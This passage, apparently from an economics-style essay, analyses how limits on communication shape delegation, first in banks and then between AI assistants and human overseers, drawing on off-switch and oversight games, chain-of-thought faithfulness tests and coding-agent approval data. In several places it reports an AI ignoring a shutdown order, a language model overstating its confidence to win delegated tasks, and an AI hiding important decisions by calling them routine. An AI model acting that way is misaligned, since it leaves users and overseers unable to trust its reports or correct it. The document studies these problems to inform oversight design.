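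The bank's manual, rather than the officer, determined the level before he gathered his information, based on factors such as the loan's size and maturity and the company's credit record. Larger and more complex loans went to higher levels, in line with Garicano's theory, so a simple comparison between levels would mix the effect of hierarchy with differences between borrowers. Liberti and Mian used the sharp cutoffs in the manual's rules, which could place two similar companies at different levels. They also compared loans for which the same officer had collected the information.

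At the two lowest levels, credit limits followed the officer's scores, and the audited figures added almost nothing. At the three higher levels, an increase of a tenth of a standard deviation in a company's financial rating raised its credit limit by about 8% more than at the lower levels, while the same increase in the officer's rating raised it by about 7% less.

The change came abruptly at the third level, apparently because of where the managers worked. Second-level managers always worked in the same branch as the loan officer, and fourth- and fifth-level managers never did. At the third level, 17 loans went to a manager in the same branch and 37 to a manager elsewhere. Managers in the same branch gave the officer's opinion much more weight than distant managers of the same rank did. Distant managers also gave more weight to the opinions of officers with at least seven years at the bank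 than to those of newer officers.

A score of 5 for professionalism takes no longer to send to another city than to the next room, so the number of available messages can't explain this. It seems to depend instead on how well the manager who receives the score knows the officer who gave it. A longer form would help little if a distant manager still couldn't tell what the officer meant by his scores.

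Liberti and Mian found no consistent difference in later defaults or profits between companies approved at high and low levels. They warn that Argentina's 2001 economic crisis makes these outcomes hard to interpret.

An Indian bank provides better evidence on results. *How Organizational Hierarchy Affects Information Production* (Skrastins and Vig, 2019) covers a state-owned bank with about 2,000 branches from 1999 to 2006. If a branch's deposits and loans stayed above a fixed threshold for two years, the bank added a layer of management and put a more senior manager in charge. About 500 branches moved up or down under this rule. Skrastins and Vig compared them, before and after each reorganization, with branches that did not change.

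They concentrated on loans to new individual borrowers that were small enough for the most junior managers to approve. A junior manager could approve such a loan both before and after the upgrade, but afterward a senior colleague could overrule him. Dessein's theory suggests that keeping a veto of this kind usually makes the principal worse off, and the bank's small loans did get worse:

| Outcome for small loans | Effect of an extra layer |
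|---|---|
| Total new lending | −9.9% |
| Number of new borrowers | −4.5% |
| Share of lending over 60 days late within a year | up 1.4 percentage points, from an average of 4.2% |
| Return on loans | down 1.0 percentage point, from an average of 7.0% |
| Spread of loan sizes (standard deviation) | −9.5% |

The last row suggests why. A manager who knows his borrowers well lends a lot to some and little to others. After an upgrade, loan sizes became more similar, as they would if the branch could no longer tell borrowers apart as well. These changes began only around the time of the upgrade. When Skrastins and Vig compared branches in the same district, the effects were smaller but still clear. Lending fell 8.3% and returns fell 0.6 percentage points.

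Larger loans showed the reverse. Before an upgrade, the branch had to mail these applications to a regional office or higher, and a decision took about two months instead of ten days. After it, the new senior manager could approve them at the branch. The branch made more of these loans and gathered more information on them, although this didn't make up for its losses on small loans. Some of those losses might have come from staff turning their attention to bigger borrowers, but the change in large loans also fits the view that less information is lost when the decision is made nearby.

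### Limited messages or biased managers

None of these studies measures how far an agent's aims differ from the principal's. A distant manager may ignore an officer's opinion because he can't understand it or because he suspects the officer wants to please a client. Skrastins and Vig say their results can't distinguish the cost of communicating from conflicts of interest.

Liberti and Mian think deliberate distortion is the less likely explanation in Argentina. An officer who wanted to mislead his superiors would have had the same reason to mislead the second-level manager, yet that manager trusted his scores. Officers also had to report accurately to be promoted. These arguments are reasonable, but a manager in the same branch can meet the client or overhear a conversation, which makes him both easier to inform and harder to deceive.

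Officers may also put less work into an opinion that someone else can ignore. *Initiative, Incentives, and Soft Information* supports this with evidence from a reorganization at a financial institution, where loan officers who received more authority put more effort into producing soft information and relied on it more. If this is the main reason reports are poor, a better channel would not improve them much, because officers would still have little reason to gather the information.

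The Indian data include one indirect measure of bias, which is how many people in a state said they had paid bribes for banking services. An extra layer of management did significantly less harm in states where more people said this. In theory, this is expected if local managers in those states were more biased, because letting them decide alone would then be less valuable. The result suggests that conflicts of interest affect the value of delegation, but not that they are the reason information gets lost.

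If bias had been the only limit on what plant managers could credibly report, an intranet would not have changed who made decisions. The intranet result therefore implies that something else also limited their messages, unless headquarters used the intranet to check managers' claims or to apply its own expertise, as in Garicano's theory.

Honest and strategic managers should also lose decisions in a different order as the channel improves. In the standard example with a fixed cost of delegating of 0.015, the principal should delegate to agents with these biases:

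| Messages available | Honest agent | Strategic agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no report) | below 0.261 | below 0.261 |
| 2 | below 0.076 | below 0.261 |
| 3 or more | never | between 0.059 and 0.261 |

When a second message becomes available, honest agents with the largest biases are the first to lose the right to decide. Strategic agents keep it until a third message is available, and then only those with the smallest biases lose it. To find out which pattern firms follow, researchers would need to know how biased managers were before the channel improved. Bloom and colleagues had a rough proxy for bias, the share of a plant manager's pay that came as a bonus. Controlling for it left the intranet estimate at −0.19, but they did not test whether intranets took more decisions from managers with large bonuses or from those with small ones.

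## An AI assistant with few messages to its human overseer

In a real firm, it is hard to tell whether headquarters distrusts a manager's report or the report just can't hold enough information. Assuming that the agent is an unbiased AI assistant, with exactly the same goals as its user, the principal, removes distrust from the model. If the user had no information of her own, she should let the assistant decide, whatever the cap on its messages. But users usually know things that their assistants don't.

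### Waiting for approval

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies an AI that aims to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. The AI can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch the AI off.

Suppose the AI has code that deletes files the human no longer wants. Running it gains the two of them 3 if her computer has version 1.0 of its operating system and loses them 1 if it has version 2.0. She knows which version she has, and the AI thinks both are equally likely. If the AI runs the code at once, they gain 1 on average. If it waits for her decision, they gain 1.5 on average, because she lets the code run only where it works. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than acting at once or not acting at all. Waiting is strictly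 better if the AI thinks the action might turn out either good or bad.

In that game the human knows everything that matters. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, gave the AI private knowledge too. In their main example, the code is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0. The AI can see which kind it is, but the human can't. These are the payoffs from running it:

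| Human's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, a human with version 1.0 refuses, because she could gain 3 or lose 5. With version 2.0 she approves, because she could gain 5 or lose only 1. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

They do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human answers as before, but legacy code now also runs on version 1.0, where she would have blocked it. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. So a rational human should sometimes let an AI that shares her goal act without asking her.

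Now let the AI send one of two messages, "legacy" or "modern", before it waits. The human can then approve exactly the two combinations that work, and the average is (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| AI decides every case alone | 0.50 |
| AI always waits, with no report | 1.00 |
| AI runs legacy code and waits on modern code | 1.75 |
| AI reports the kind of code and always waits | 2.00 |

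Because the assistant and the human share a goal, it doesn't matter which of them chooses the arrangement. The human would delegate the legacy cases and keep the modern ones if she got no report, but would keep all the cases if she got a two-message report.

### What a question tells the human

Garber and colleagues point out that waiting can itself be a message of up to one bit. If the human knows that the AI runs legacy code at once, she can infer from being asked that the code is modern. In the file example this doesn't help her, because she would give the same answers without it.

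In another of their examples, the human does need to consider what the AI's question means. The human and the AI each see a number that is equally likely to be 1 or 2. Acting gains 2 if the numbers differ and loses 1 if they match. If the AI always asks before acting, the human approves every time, because acting gains 0.5 on average whichever number she sees. If the AI instead acts at once when it sees a 1 and asks only when it sees a 2, a question tells her that the AI has a 2. She then approves only if she has a 1, and the average gain rises to 0.75. If she ignored what the question meant, she would still approve every time, and the average would be 0.5 again.

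An AI that asks about everything gives up this extra message. With two ordinary messages, it no longer needs the extra one, because it can report its number, always wait, and earn them an average of 1.

### Why deference can fall and rise again

A larger vocabulary can't lower the best joint payoff, because the pair can always ignore the extra messages. Garber and colleagues also settled the two extremes. If the AI has a different message for everything it might see, always waiting is optimal. If the human can report everything she sees to the AI, never waiting is optimal, because her message then works as a complete instruction. (When both can report everything, either arrangement is as good as the other.)

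Garber and colleagues showed that the AI does not necessarily wait more often as its vocabulary grows from one message toward a full report. In a version of their example, the AI sees one of two rare signals, each in 1% of rounds, or an ordinary case in the other 98%. The human sees A, B, C or D, all equally likely. The table gives the total payoff from acting in each combination over 400 typical rounds. In those rounds, each combination with a rare signal comes up once and each combination with an ordinary case comes up 98 times.

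| Human sees | First rare signal | Second rare signal | Ordinary case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| B | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| C | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 10 |

(The original has 1 in place of 1.5. With that number, the two best arrangements for a two-message AI tie, so the example needs a small change to work.)

With one message, the human can't tell the AI's three observations apart. If the AI always waits, she approves only when she sees D, and the total is 30. The AI could handle the ordinary cases alone, but it would then earn 9.5 on them instead of 10, so it always waits.

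A second message lets the AI say which rare signal it has seen. The human can then approve in A and D after the first signal and in B and D after the second, which raises the total for the rare signals from 20 to 30. But if the AI also waits in ordinary cases, it has to use one of the same two messages for them. If they share a message with the second signal, the human approves ordinary cases in B as well as D, and they yield only 9. They yield 9.5 if the AI handles them alone, so it now waits in just 2% of rounds.

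A third message lets the AI report ordinary cases separately. The human then approves them in C and D, they earn 11.5, and the AI once again always waits.

| Messages | Ordinary cases if the AI waits | Ordinary cases if it acts alone | Best total | How often it waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.5 | 30 | 100% |
| 2 | 9 | 9.5 | 39.5 | 2% |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.5 | 41.5 | 100% |

By making the rare signals rarer, one can bring the middle figure as close to zero as one likes.

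Garber and colleagues explain this by looking at the sets of cases in which the pair can arrange to act. If the AI has one message and always waits, the human can choose only whole rows of the table. If the AI acts alone on something it sees, it adds a whole column to the set. Each further message lets the human choose rows separately for another group of columns. The pair picks the best set available, and when a better one becomes available, it may require either more waiting or less.

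Giving the human better information can have the same effect as an extra message. In a variant of the file example with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the AI always waits if the human knows only the first digit of her version. If she knows the full number, the AI runs one of the two kinds of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Making the AI less informed can also make it wait less. Attempts to make an AI more deferential by giving its overseer more information, or the AI less, could therefore make it less deferential.

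This matters more when making the AI wait anyway would lose more of the payoff. With two messages in the 400-round example, always waiting would give a payoff of 39 instead of 39.5, a loss of about 1%. In the file example with no report, it would lose 43%. Garber and colleagues leave open whether cases like theirs are common in practice. I take the result as a warning against assuming a steady trend rather than as a forecast that deference will fall.

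### If the AI is biased or the human makes mistakes

All this assumes that the AI shares the human's goal. Suppose instead that the AI gets an extra gain, g, whenever the code in the file example runs. The human's average payoff then depends on g, on whether the AI can tell her what kind of code it is, and on whether she can force the AI to wait.

| AI's extra gain (g) | No report, free to act | No report, must wait | Two messages, free to act | Two messages, must wait |
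|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 1.75 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Between 1 and 5 | 1.75 | 1.00 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| Above 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

Without a report, she should leave the AI free to act unless its bias is large. With two messages, she loses nothing by making it wait, and she gains if g is above 1. An AI that has to wait reports truthfully here, however biased it is. Each message gets the code approved on exactly one of the two versions, so a lie wouldn't make the code more likely to run. The standard example lacks this convenient feature.

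The human's mistakes, by contrast, favor letting the AI decide alone. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, an AI that reports and always waits earns them 2 − 3.5e, while one that runs legacy code without asking earns 1.75 − 2.5e. Once she is wrong more than a quarter of the time, the AI should stop asking about legacy code. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the extreme example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

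### When each question takes effort

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, looked at what happens when answering the assistant's questions burdens the human. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of shared-goal games that includes the off-switch game.) They imagine a household robot that asks whether it should shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. This robot would never do anything its owner objected to, but it would be practically useless. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts on an uncertain guess without asking.

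In the file example, suppose each question lowers the pair's payoff by c. With two messages, the AI should ask about everything if c is below 0.5, only about modern code if c is between 0.5 and 2.5, and about nothing if c is higher. Without a report, it should ask only about modern code for any c below 2.5. The second message therefore adds nothing when c is between 0.5 and 2.5, because the AI doesn't ask about the cases in which it would use that message. The second message returns the legacy decisions to the human only if c is below 0.5.

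Freedman and Gleave add that human error and human effort are hard to reduce at the same time. People judge long plans badly, so an AI that needs reliable answers should ask about small, simple steps, but then it has to ask many more questions.

Questions that are costly to ask also need to be understood. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot about to grab an item from a high shelf. The robot's sensors detect whether the shelf is sound, but its operator can't see this. She gains 430 from the grab if the shelf is sound and loses 840 if it is damaged. She puts the chance of damage at 30%, so she expects to gain 49 and would let the robot go ahead. Asking her costs 100.

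If the overseer treats the question as routine, she approves, and the robot has spent 100 for nothing, so it doesn't ask even when it knows that the shelf will collapse. If they both understand that it asks only about damaged shelves, the question alone makes her stop it. The robot isn't sure that she minds such accidents, but it should then ask if it thinks the chance that she does is above 100/840, or about 12%. Tong suggests designing the interface so that questions are credible, or scarce enough to be informative. If the robot always had to ask, its questions would be neither credible nor scarce.

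### More than one round

Over many rounds, the messages available to the human also start to matter. Freedman and Gleave describe a game of 100 rounds with two actions, one that loses 1 each time and one that gains 1. The AI proposes the bad action, and the human tells it to shut down. The AI would obey if there were only one round, but with 99 left it does better to skip a turn and then propose the other action, so it ignores the order.

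The overseer has only two replies, so "shut down" has to cover both "not this action" and "stop altogether". Freedman and Gleave add a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves the AI on. If the overseer still says "shut down", the AI can infer that nothing else is worth trying, so it has no reason to disobey.

Repetition also lets the two sides learn when to ask. This is useful because finding the best arrangement can be computationally intractable, as Garber and colleagues showed. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), an AI chooses in each round between acting and asking, while a human chooses between trusting it and stepping in. In a simulated grid with patches of lava, the AI learned to ask near the lava and the simulated human learned to step in there, although she could only pick a random safe move. The pair then reached the goal without entering the lava.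 Neither side has private information in this game, so it doesn't test what happens when the AI can't say all it knows.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes steady deference through a ranking in which the AI puts waiting for the human above everything else, telling the truth further down, and the task last. The AI then waits whenever it can, whatever either side knows, so an extra message can't make it wait less. In the file example, the human and AI together lose 0.75 per round under this ranking if the AI can't report the kind of code, and nothing if it can.

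Garber and colleagues give a reason why someone might accept that loss. The two players in these games try to maximize payoffs that may leave out some of what the human cares about. If so, she could be worse off when the AI bypasses her to earn the highest payoff than when it waits.

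## Whether richer channels from machines return decisions to people

In the file example, an assistant with two messages could leave every decision to its user. Today's language models can write pages about a single command, so a shortage of messages should rarely keep people from making decisions themselves. But a report improves a decision only if the system expresses what it knows, the report is true, and the person can absorb it and notice when it is wrong. Letting the system say more doesn't help her if one of the other conditions is the limiting factor.

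The honest agent with a bias of 0.05 had to send about 2,530 bits before the principal should make a thousand decisions herself. If the agent can now send a million bits, but she has only 90 seconds and takes in 10 bits a second, she absorbs 900 bits, or 0.9 per decision. She would lose 0.024 per decision if she made them all herself, compared with 0.0025 if she delegated them all. She would do best to keep about 230 decisions and delegate the rest, even if the agent could send two million bits.

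False reports can also make extra detail useless. As with garbled messages, if a tenth of this agent's figures were random, the principal would do better to delegate no matter how much she read, even if she could tell which figures were random.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

An AI system can communicate through written reasoning, summaries, charts and answers to follow-up questions, and researchers are building tools that read a model's internal activity directly. Much of the evidence on people's decisions concerns written explanations. But *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that most studies of these explanations have measured trust and reliance, and few have measured whether people decided better.

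*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured how accurately people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from a model that got 60% of them right.

| What people saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The model's answer only | 48.5% |
| The answer with predicted probabilities | 47.0% |
| The answer with an expert's explanation | 55.5% |
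| The answer with an explanation by a language model | 72.5% |

People who read the language model's explanations did better than the model alone. They agreed with 89.2% of its correct answers but caught only 47.5% of its wrong ones. This is good evidence that a richer message can help, but the experiment seems to have been small, since the percentages are consistent with about 200 answers for each kind of support.

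In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), help from a language model also raised the accuracy of 46 physicians, from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they judged that a cited source supported the model's answer, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time instead of 34%, but they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time instead of 92%.

Suppose a physician and the model disagree and one of them is right. At these rates, a supporting citation makes a correct final answer more likely only if the model is right in more than 57% of such cases. (The citations weren't assigned at random, so part of the difference may come from the questions themselves.)

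*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, found that AI help improved people's performance, especially when the AI explained itself. On average, though, people and AI together did not outperform the better of the two working alone. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had found across 106 experiments that the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) cites a case in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. A principal who cared only about accuracy would delegate that task to the AI, even though its advice would make her own decisions much more accurate.

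*AutoAnalysis* also found larger gains when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Dividing a task this way is closer to delegating some decisions than to keeping them all and asking for better reports.

The company that trains a system also affects what it can express. *Behavioural feasible set* compared versions of Meta's Llama model before and after training meant to make it safe and honest. After this training, the model was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. A manager who asks such a system for a fuller explanation may just get more detail about the same recommendation.

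### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers test whether these steps reflect what produced the answer by adding a hint to the question, such as a remark that favors a wrong option. If the model switches to that option without mentioning the hint, its written steps omit what led to its answer. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026).

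Other tests interfere with the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes how researchers cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake into it, or replace it with filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the written steps.

Some results are more encouraging. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models not trained to reason, though it used only one kind of hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. It also cites work showing that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A reader should therefore probably trust the written steps more on problems that are hard for the model, but the steps may also be hardest for her to follow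 on those problems.

An AI model that leaves out its real reasons may still recommend the right action, and it may not be hiding them on purpose. But suppose it recommends a supplier because that supplier was listed first in the file, then justifies the choice on price. A manager who approves the recommendation after checking the prices hasn't checked how the AI made the choice.

### Claiming confidence to win the job

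Incentives create a further problem. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an agent that earns a fee whenever the user delegates a task to it. The agent knows whether it is likely to succeed and reports either high or low confidence. The user can delegate or do the task herself, which takes more effort but always works. She sees how well the agent does only if she delegates.

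Suppose a finished task is worth 100 to a person, doing it herself takes effort she values at 50, and the agent's fee is 20. She should delegate if the agent is more than 70% likely to succeed. Half the tasks are easy for the agent and half are hard. It succeeds at 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. If it honestly reports which tasks are easy, she delegates those. Across all tasks, she then gains an average of 10 more per task than if she did everything herself.

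Arghal and colleagues proved that honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium in their two-round game. If the user believed the agent was always truthful, she would blame any failure on bad luck, so the agent could claim high confidence on a hard task without hurting its reputation. More trust can make this worse, because a user who thinks well of the agent forgives failures more readily. The agent may also sometimes hide that a task is easy, but only if the user thinks fewer than half of agents are honest.

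They then put a language model in the agent's place and gave it the true chance of success on each task, so false reports could not come from misjudging those chances. The model reported high confidence on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete and on 56% of those it would probably fail. Where the theory predicts it will always report high confidence on hard tasks, it did so 72% of the time. It seems to have underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

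In the example above, suppose the agent reports high confidence on every easy task and on 56% of the hard ones. A high report then means a 68% chance of success, just below the 70% the user needs to delegate. If she understands this, she never delegates and gains nothing, but if she takes the reports at face value, she loses 1.2 per task on average.

In the standard example, poor reports were a reason to delegate because the agent was certain to know the best action. Here the user doubts whether the agent can do the work, so poor reports can lead her to do it herself, which keeps the decision with her but gives up the agent's help.

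Using the language model's measured behavior, Arghal and colleagues calculated that a user who believes its reports loses 68% of the gains that an honest agent would bring her. Knowing exactly how the agent distorts its reports would recover only 29% of that loss, because the reports no longer contain the information needed to recover the rest. The models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested added their bias to a number, so the principal could subtract it. She can't correct a false "high" this way because it looks the same as a true one.

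A finer scale did not solve the problem. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the model could report any level of confidence. Its stated confidence was on average 0.285 higher for correct answers than for wrong ones when it was asked outside the game, but only 0.139 higher inside the game. Among answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.90, accuracy fell from 86.8% outside the game to 74.0% inside it.

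A more capable agent reduces the harm because delegating to it is safer, even though its reports are just as unreliable. When every agent is strategic, a user who believes the reports does better than she would without an agent if more than 64% of agents are of the more able type.

Making messages easier to write can weaken truthfulness in another way. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that academic reviewers used to treat a polished manuscript as a sign of months of work, and that AI has made this sign worthless. The same could happen to the long written case that headquarters demanded for a large budget. If the manager can have an AI write it with little effort, he can exaggerate freely again, and at a bias of 0.2 headquarters should let him decide instead of reading his case and deciding itself.

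### How much a person can take in

Kostakos also expects AI to end up reviewing what AI writes, because it writes faster than people can read. Several researchers have estimated how fast people take in information. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the overall rate of human behavior at about 10 bits a second. An expert typist, for example, types about ten characters a second, and English carries only about one bit per character because readers can guess much of what comes next.

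Estimates for speech vary more. As the French research agency CNRS explains in *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, Coupé and colleagues (2019) multiplied the bits in a syllable by the syllables spoken per second and got about 39 bits a second in each of 17 languages. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) found only 13 bits a second in English conversation, because it allowed for how well a listener can predict the next word from the previous ones. The table shows how long 2,530 bits would take at some of the published rates.

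| Activity | Bits per second | Time for 2,530 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Human behavior overall | 10 | 4 minutes 13 seconds |
| Listening to English | 13 | 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| Speech in 17 languages | 39 | 1 minute 5 seconds |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 | 56 to 90 seconds |

According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object to the 10-bit figure because the limit appears to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. The objection makes little difference here because a principal reading a report is thinking deliberately.

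Faster equipment may not help much either. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that the 10-bit rate counts only distinctions that change the outcome of a task. A brain implant could pick up many more signals without helping its user make those distinctions faster.

At one bit per character, 2,530 bits amount to about 500 words of English. A reader would need to spend only four minutes on a thousand small decisions if every word bore on them and they knew at once what each word implied. Neither is true of most reports. One remedy is to tell people only what they don't already know. *ComplLLM* (2026), for example, trains language models to find signals that add to the information a decision-maker already has.

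### When AI writes most of the code

A software company shows what can happen when there is much more to review. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of code changes merged per engineer within a year, with the help of AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, about 90% of the changes carried the company's label for AI work.

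The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its level then, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that got a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Based on the percentages and the growth in volume, people reviewed roughly twice as many changes as before, and the number of changes that got a written comment rose by about two thirds. But the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Whether people gained or lost decisions depends on whether one counts the decisions they made or their share of all decisions.

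Reading speed probably wasn't the main limit. The median change in April 2026 had 61 lines. If each line has 40 characters and code is as predictable as English, that is about 2,400 bits, which takes four minutes to read at 10 bits a second. A developer who reviewed 44 such changes a month, as many as the average developer wrote, would need about three hours to read them. Some changes are much larger, but working out whether code is right usually takes longer than reading it.

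The company's code did not get noticeably worse. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss some defects and give little indication of how easy the code will be to maintain. Still, they found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, so the company may have been right to let people review a smaller share of the work.

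### Approving without reviewing

Coding agents often ask before they run a command, which formally leaves the decision with the user. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users approved them without thinking.

Anthropic ran a more telling experiment, in which it had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check the default, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own files.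 But the decline over a session suggests that repeated requests make people less attentive.

Many users avoid the requests altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start with approvals switched off, according to Anthropic. In an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some may have stopped approving each step and watched for trouble instead.

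Agents' requests for approval often give users too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without explaining what the command would do to the files. A request to run a setup script, for example, can look routine whatever the script does. In such cases, a more informative request could directly improve the user's decision.

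The best sign that richer channels might return decisions to people is how users respond to plans. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to run single commands. People have more to disagree with in a plan, so the gap doesn't reflect vigilance alone. But plans also tell users what the agent is trying to do, and users see fewer plans than command requests, so they may review plans more carefully.

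If people approve everything, the agent has more authority than the rules give it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. It also suggests adding test proposals that contain serious errors, but would do no harm if approved, to see whether reviewers notice. An employer could use such a test to find out whether its reviewers still make decisions or just approve whatever the agent proposes.

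### When checking takes effort

A person may let errors through even if she knows how to find them, because checking takes work. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI, or delegate it and check the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself. She chooses the option that suits her best. Her employer cares more about failures than she does but sees only the outcome.

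In their main numerical example, the AI succeeds at 65% of tasks and the worker at 75%. If she puts effort s into checking, which costs her s, she catches a share

1 − 1/(1 + 2αs)

of the AI's errors, where α measures how good she is at checking. She gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while her employer gains 14 or loses 12 and also bears 30% of her costs. Suppose that doing a task by hand costs her 2. She then always prefers to delegate, but her skill at checking determines what happens next.

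| Worker | Errors caught | Tasks that succeed | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works by hand, without AI | – | 75% | 6.9 |
| Poor checker (α = 0.1) | 0% | 65% | 4.9 |
| Average checker (α = 0.5) | 42% | 76% | 7.5 |
| Good checker (α = 2) | 71% | 84% | 9.4 |

The poor checker delegates without checking because finding the errors would take more effort than catching them is worth to her. She benefits by avoiding the work, but her employer loses. An explanation that made the AI's errors easier to find would in effect raise α and could turn her into an average checker, but one that only made the AI's answers more convincing would not.

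A small difference in skill can abruptly change how much a worker delegates. Suppose a faster worker can do the task by hand at a cost of 1. She does every task herself if her α is 0.35, but at 0.36 she delegates them all and catches about 35% of the AI's errors. Huang and colleagues show that such jumps don't depend on these particular formulas. A slightly better explanation could therefore make delegating with checks just attractive enough for a worker to hand over all her tasks.

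Better AI also weakens the reason to check. If the AI succeeded at 90% of tasks, the average checker in the table would stop checking. More tasks would succeed than before, so neither she nor her employer would have reason to object, but she would no longer influence the result.

Some results are easy to check whatever the AI reports. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, note that one can delegate a task without trusting the agent when the result is easy to verify, as with a mathematical proof that software can check. Open-ended research needs either a trusted agent or expensive oversight. Easy verification is therefore often a reason to delegate, because the principal can let the agent work as it likes and reject what fails. This protects her from bad results, but the agent still makes the choices that lead to them.

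### More decisions than anyone can review

People who expect better channels to return decisions to humans can argue that humans are able to take in a lot of information. An hour a day at 10 bits a second is 36,000 bits. With an honest agent whose bias is 0.05, that is enough for a person to keep about 14,000 one-number decisions, or about 140 decisions with a hundred parts each. If current reports convey far less than this because they are vague, repetitive or badly timed, better reports could return many decisions to people. The response to plans and the LSAT experiment both suggest this.

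But the principal can still take in only 36,000 bits in her hour, however much the AI does. If it made 1,400 hundred-part decisions a day instead of 140, she could keep about a tenth of them, however clearly it explained the rest. She should also keep fewer decisions if the AI's aims move closer to hers. At a bias of 0.01, she needs 485 bits instead of 253 on each hundred-part decision to do as well as she would by delegating it, so her hour covers only about 74 of them.

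She could have a second AI read the reports and pick out what matters, as the software company did with its automated reviewers. This saves her time, but the second AI's summaries have to get through the same four steps. If it makes the same mistakes as the first AI, or has the same goals, she learns little from its approval.

The evidence so far favors the view that the number of decisions will grow faster than better channels can keep up with, at least as measured by the share of decisions that people review. People may still keep substantial influence, because some decisions matter more than others. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions a day, and 20 of them matter a hundred times as much as each of the others. By reviewing only those 20, the principal covers about two thirds of what is at stake.

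To do this, she has to know which 20 they are. A rule might identify them, such as one requiring her approval for anything irreversible or above a certain sum. Otherwise, the AI has to identify them, and she again depends on its truthfulness. It could keep important decisions for itself by labeling them routine.
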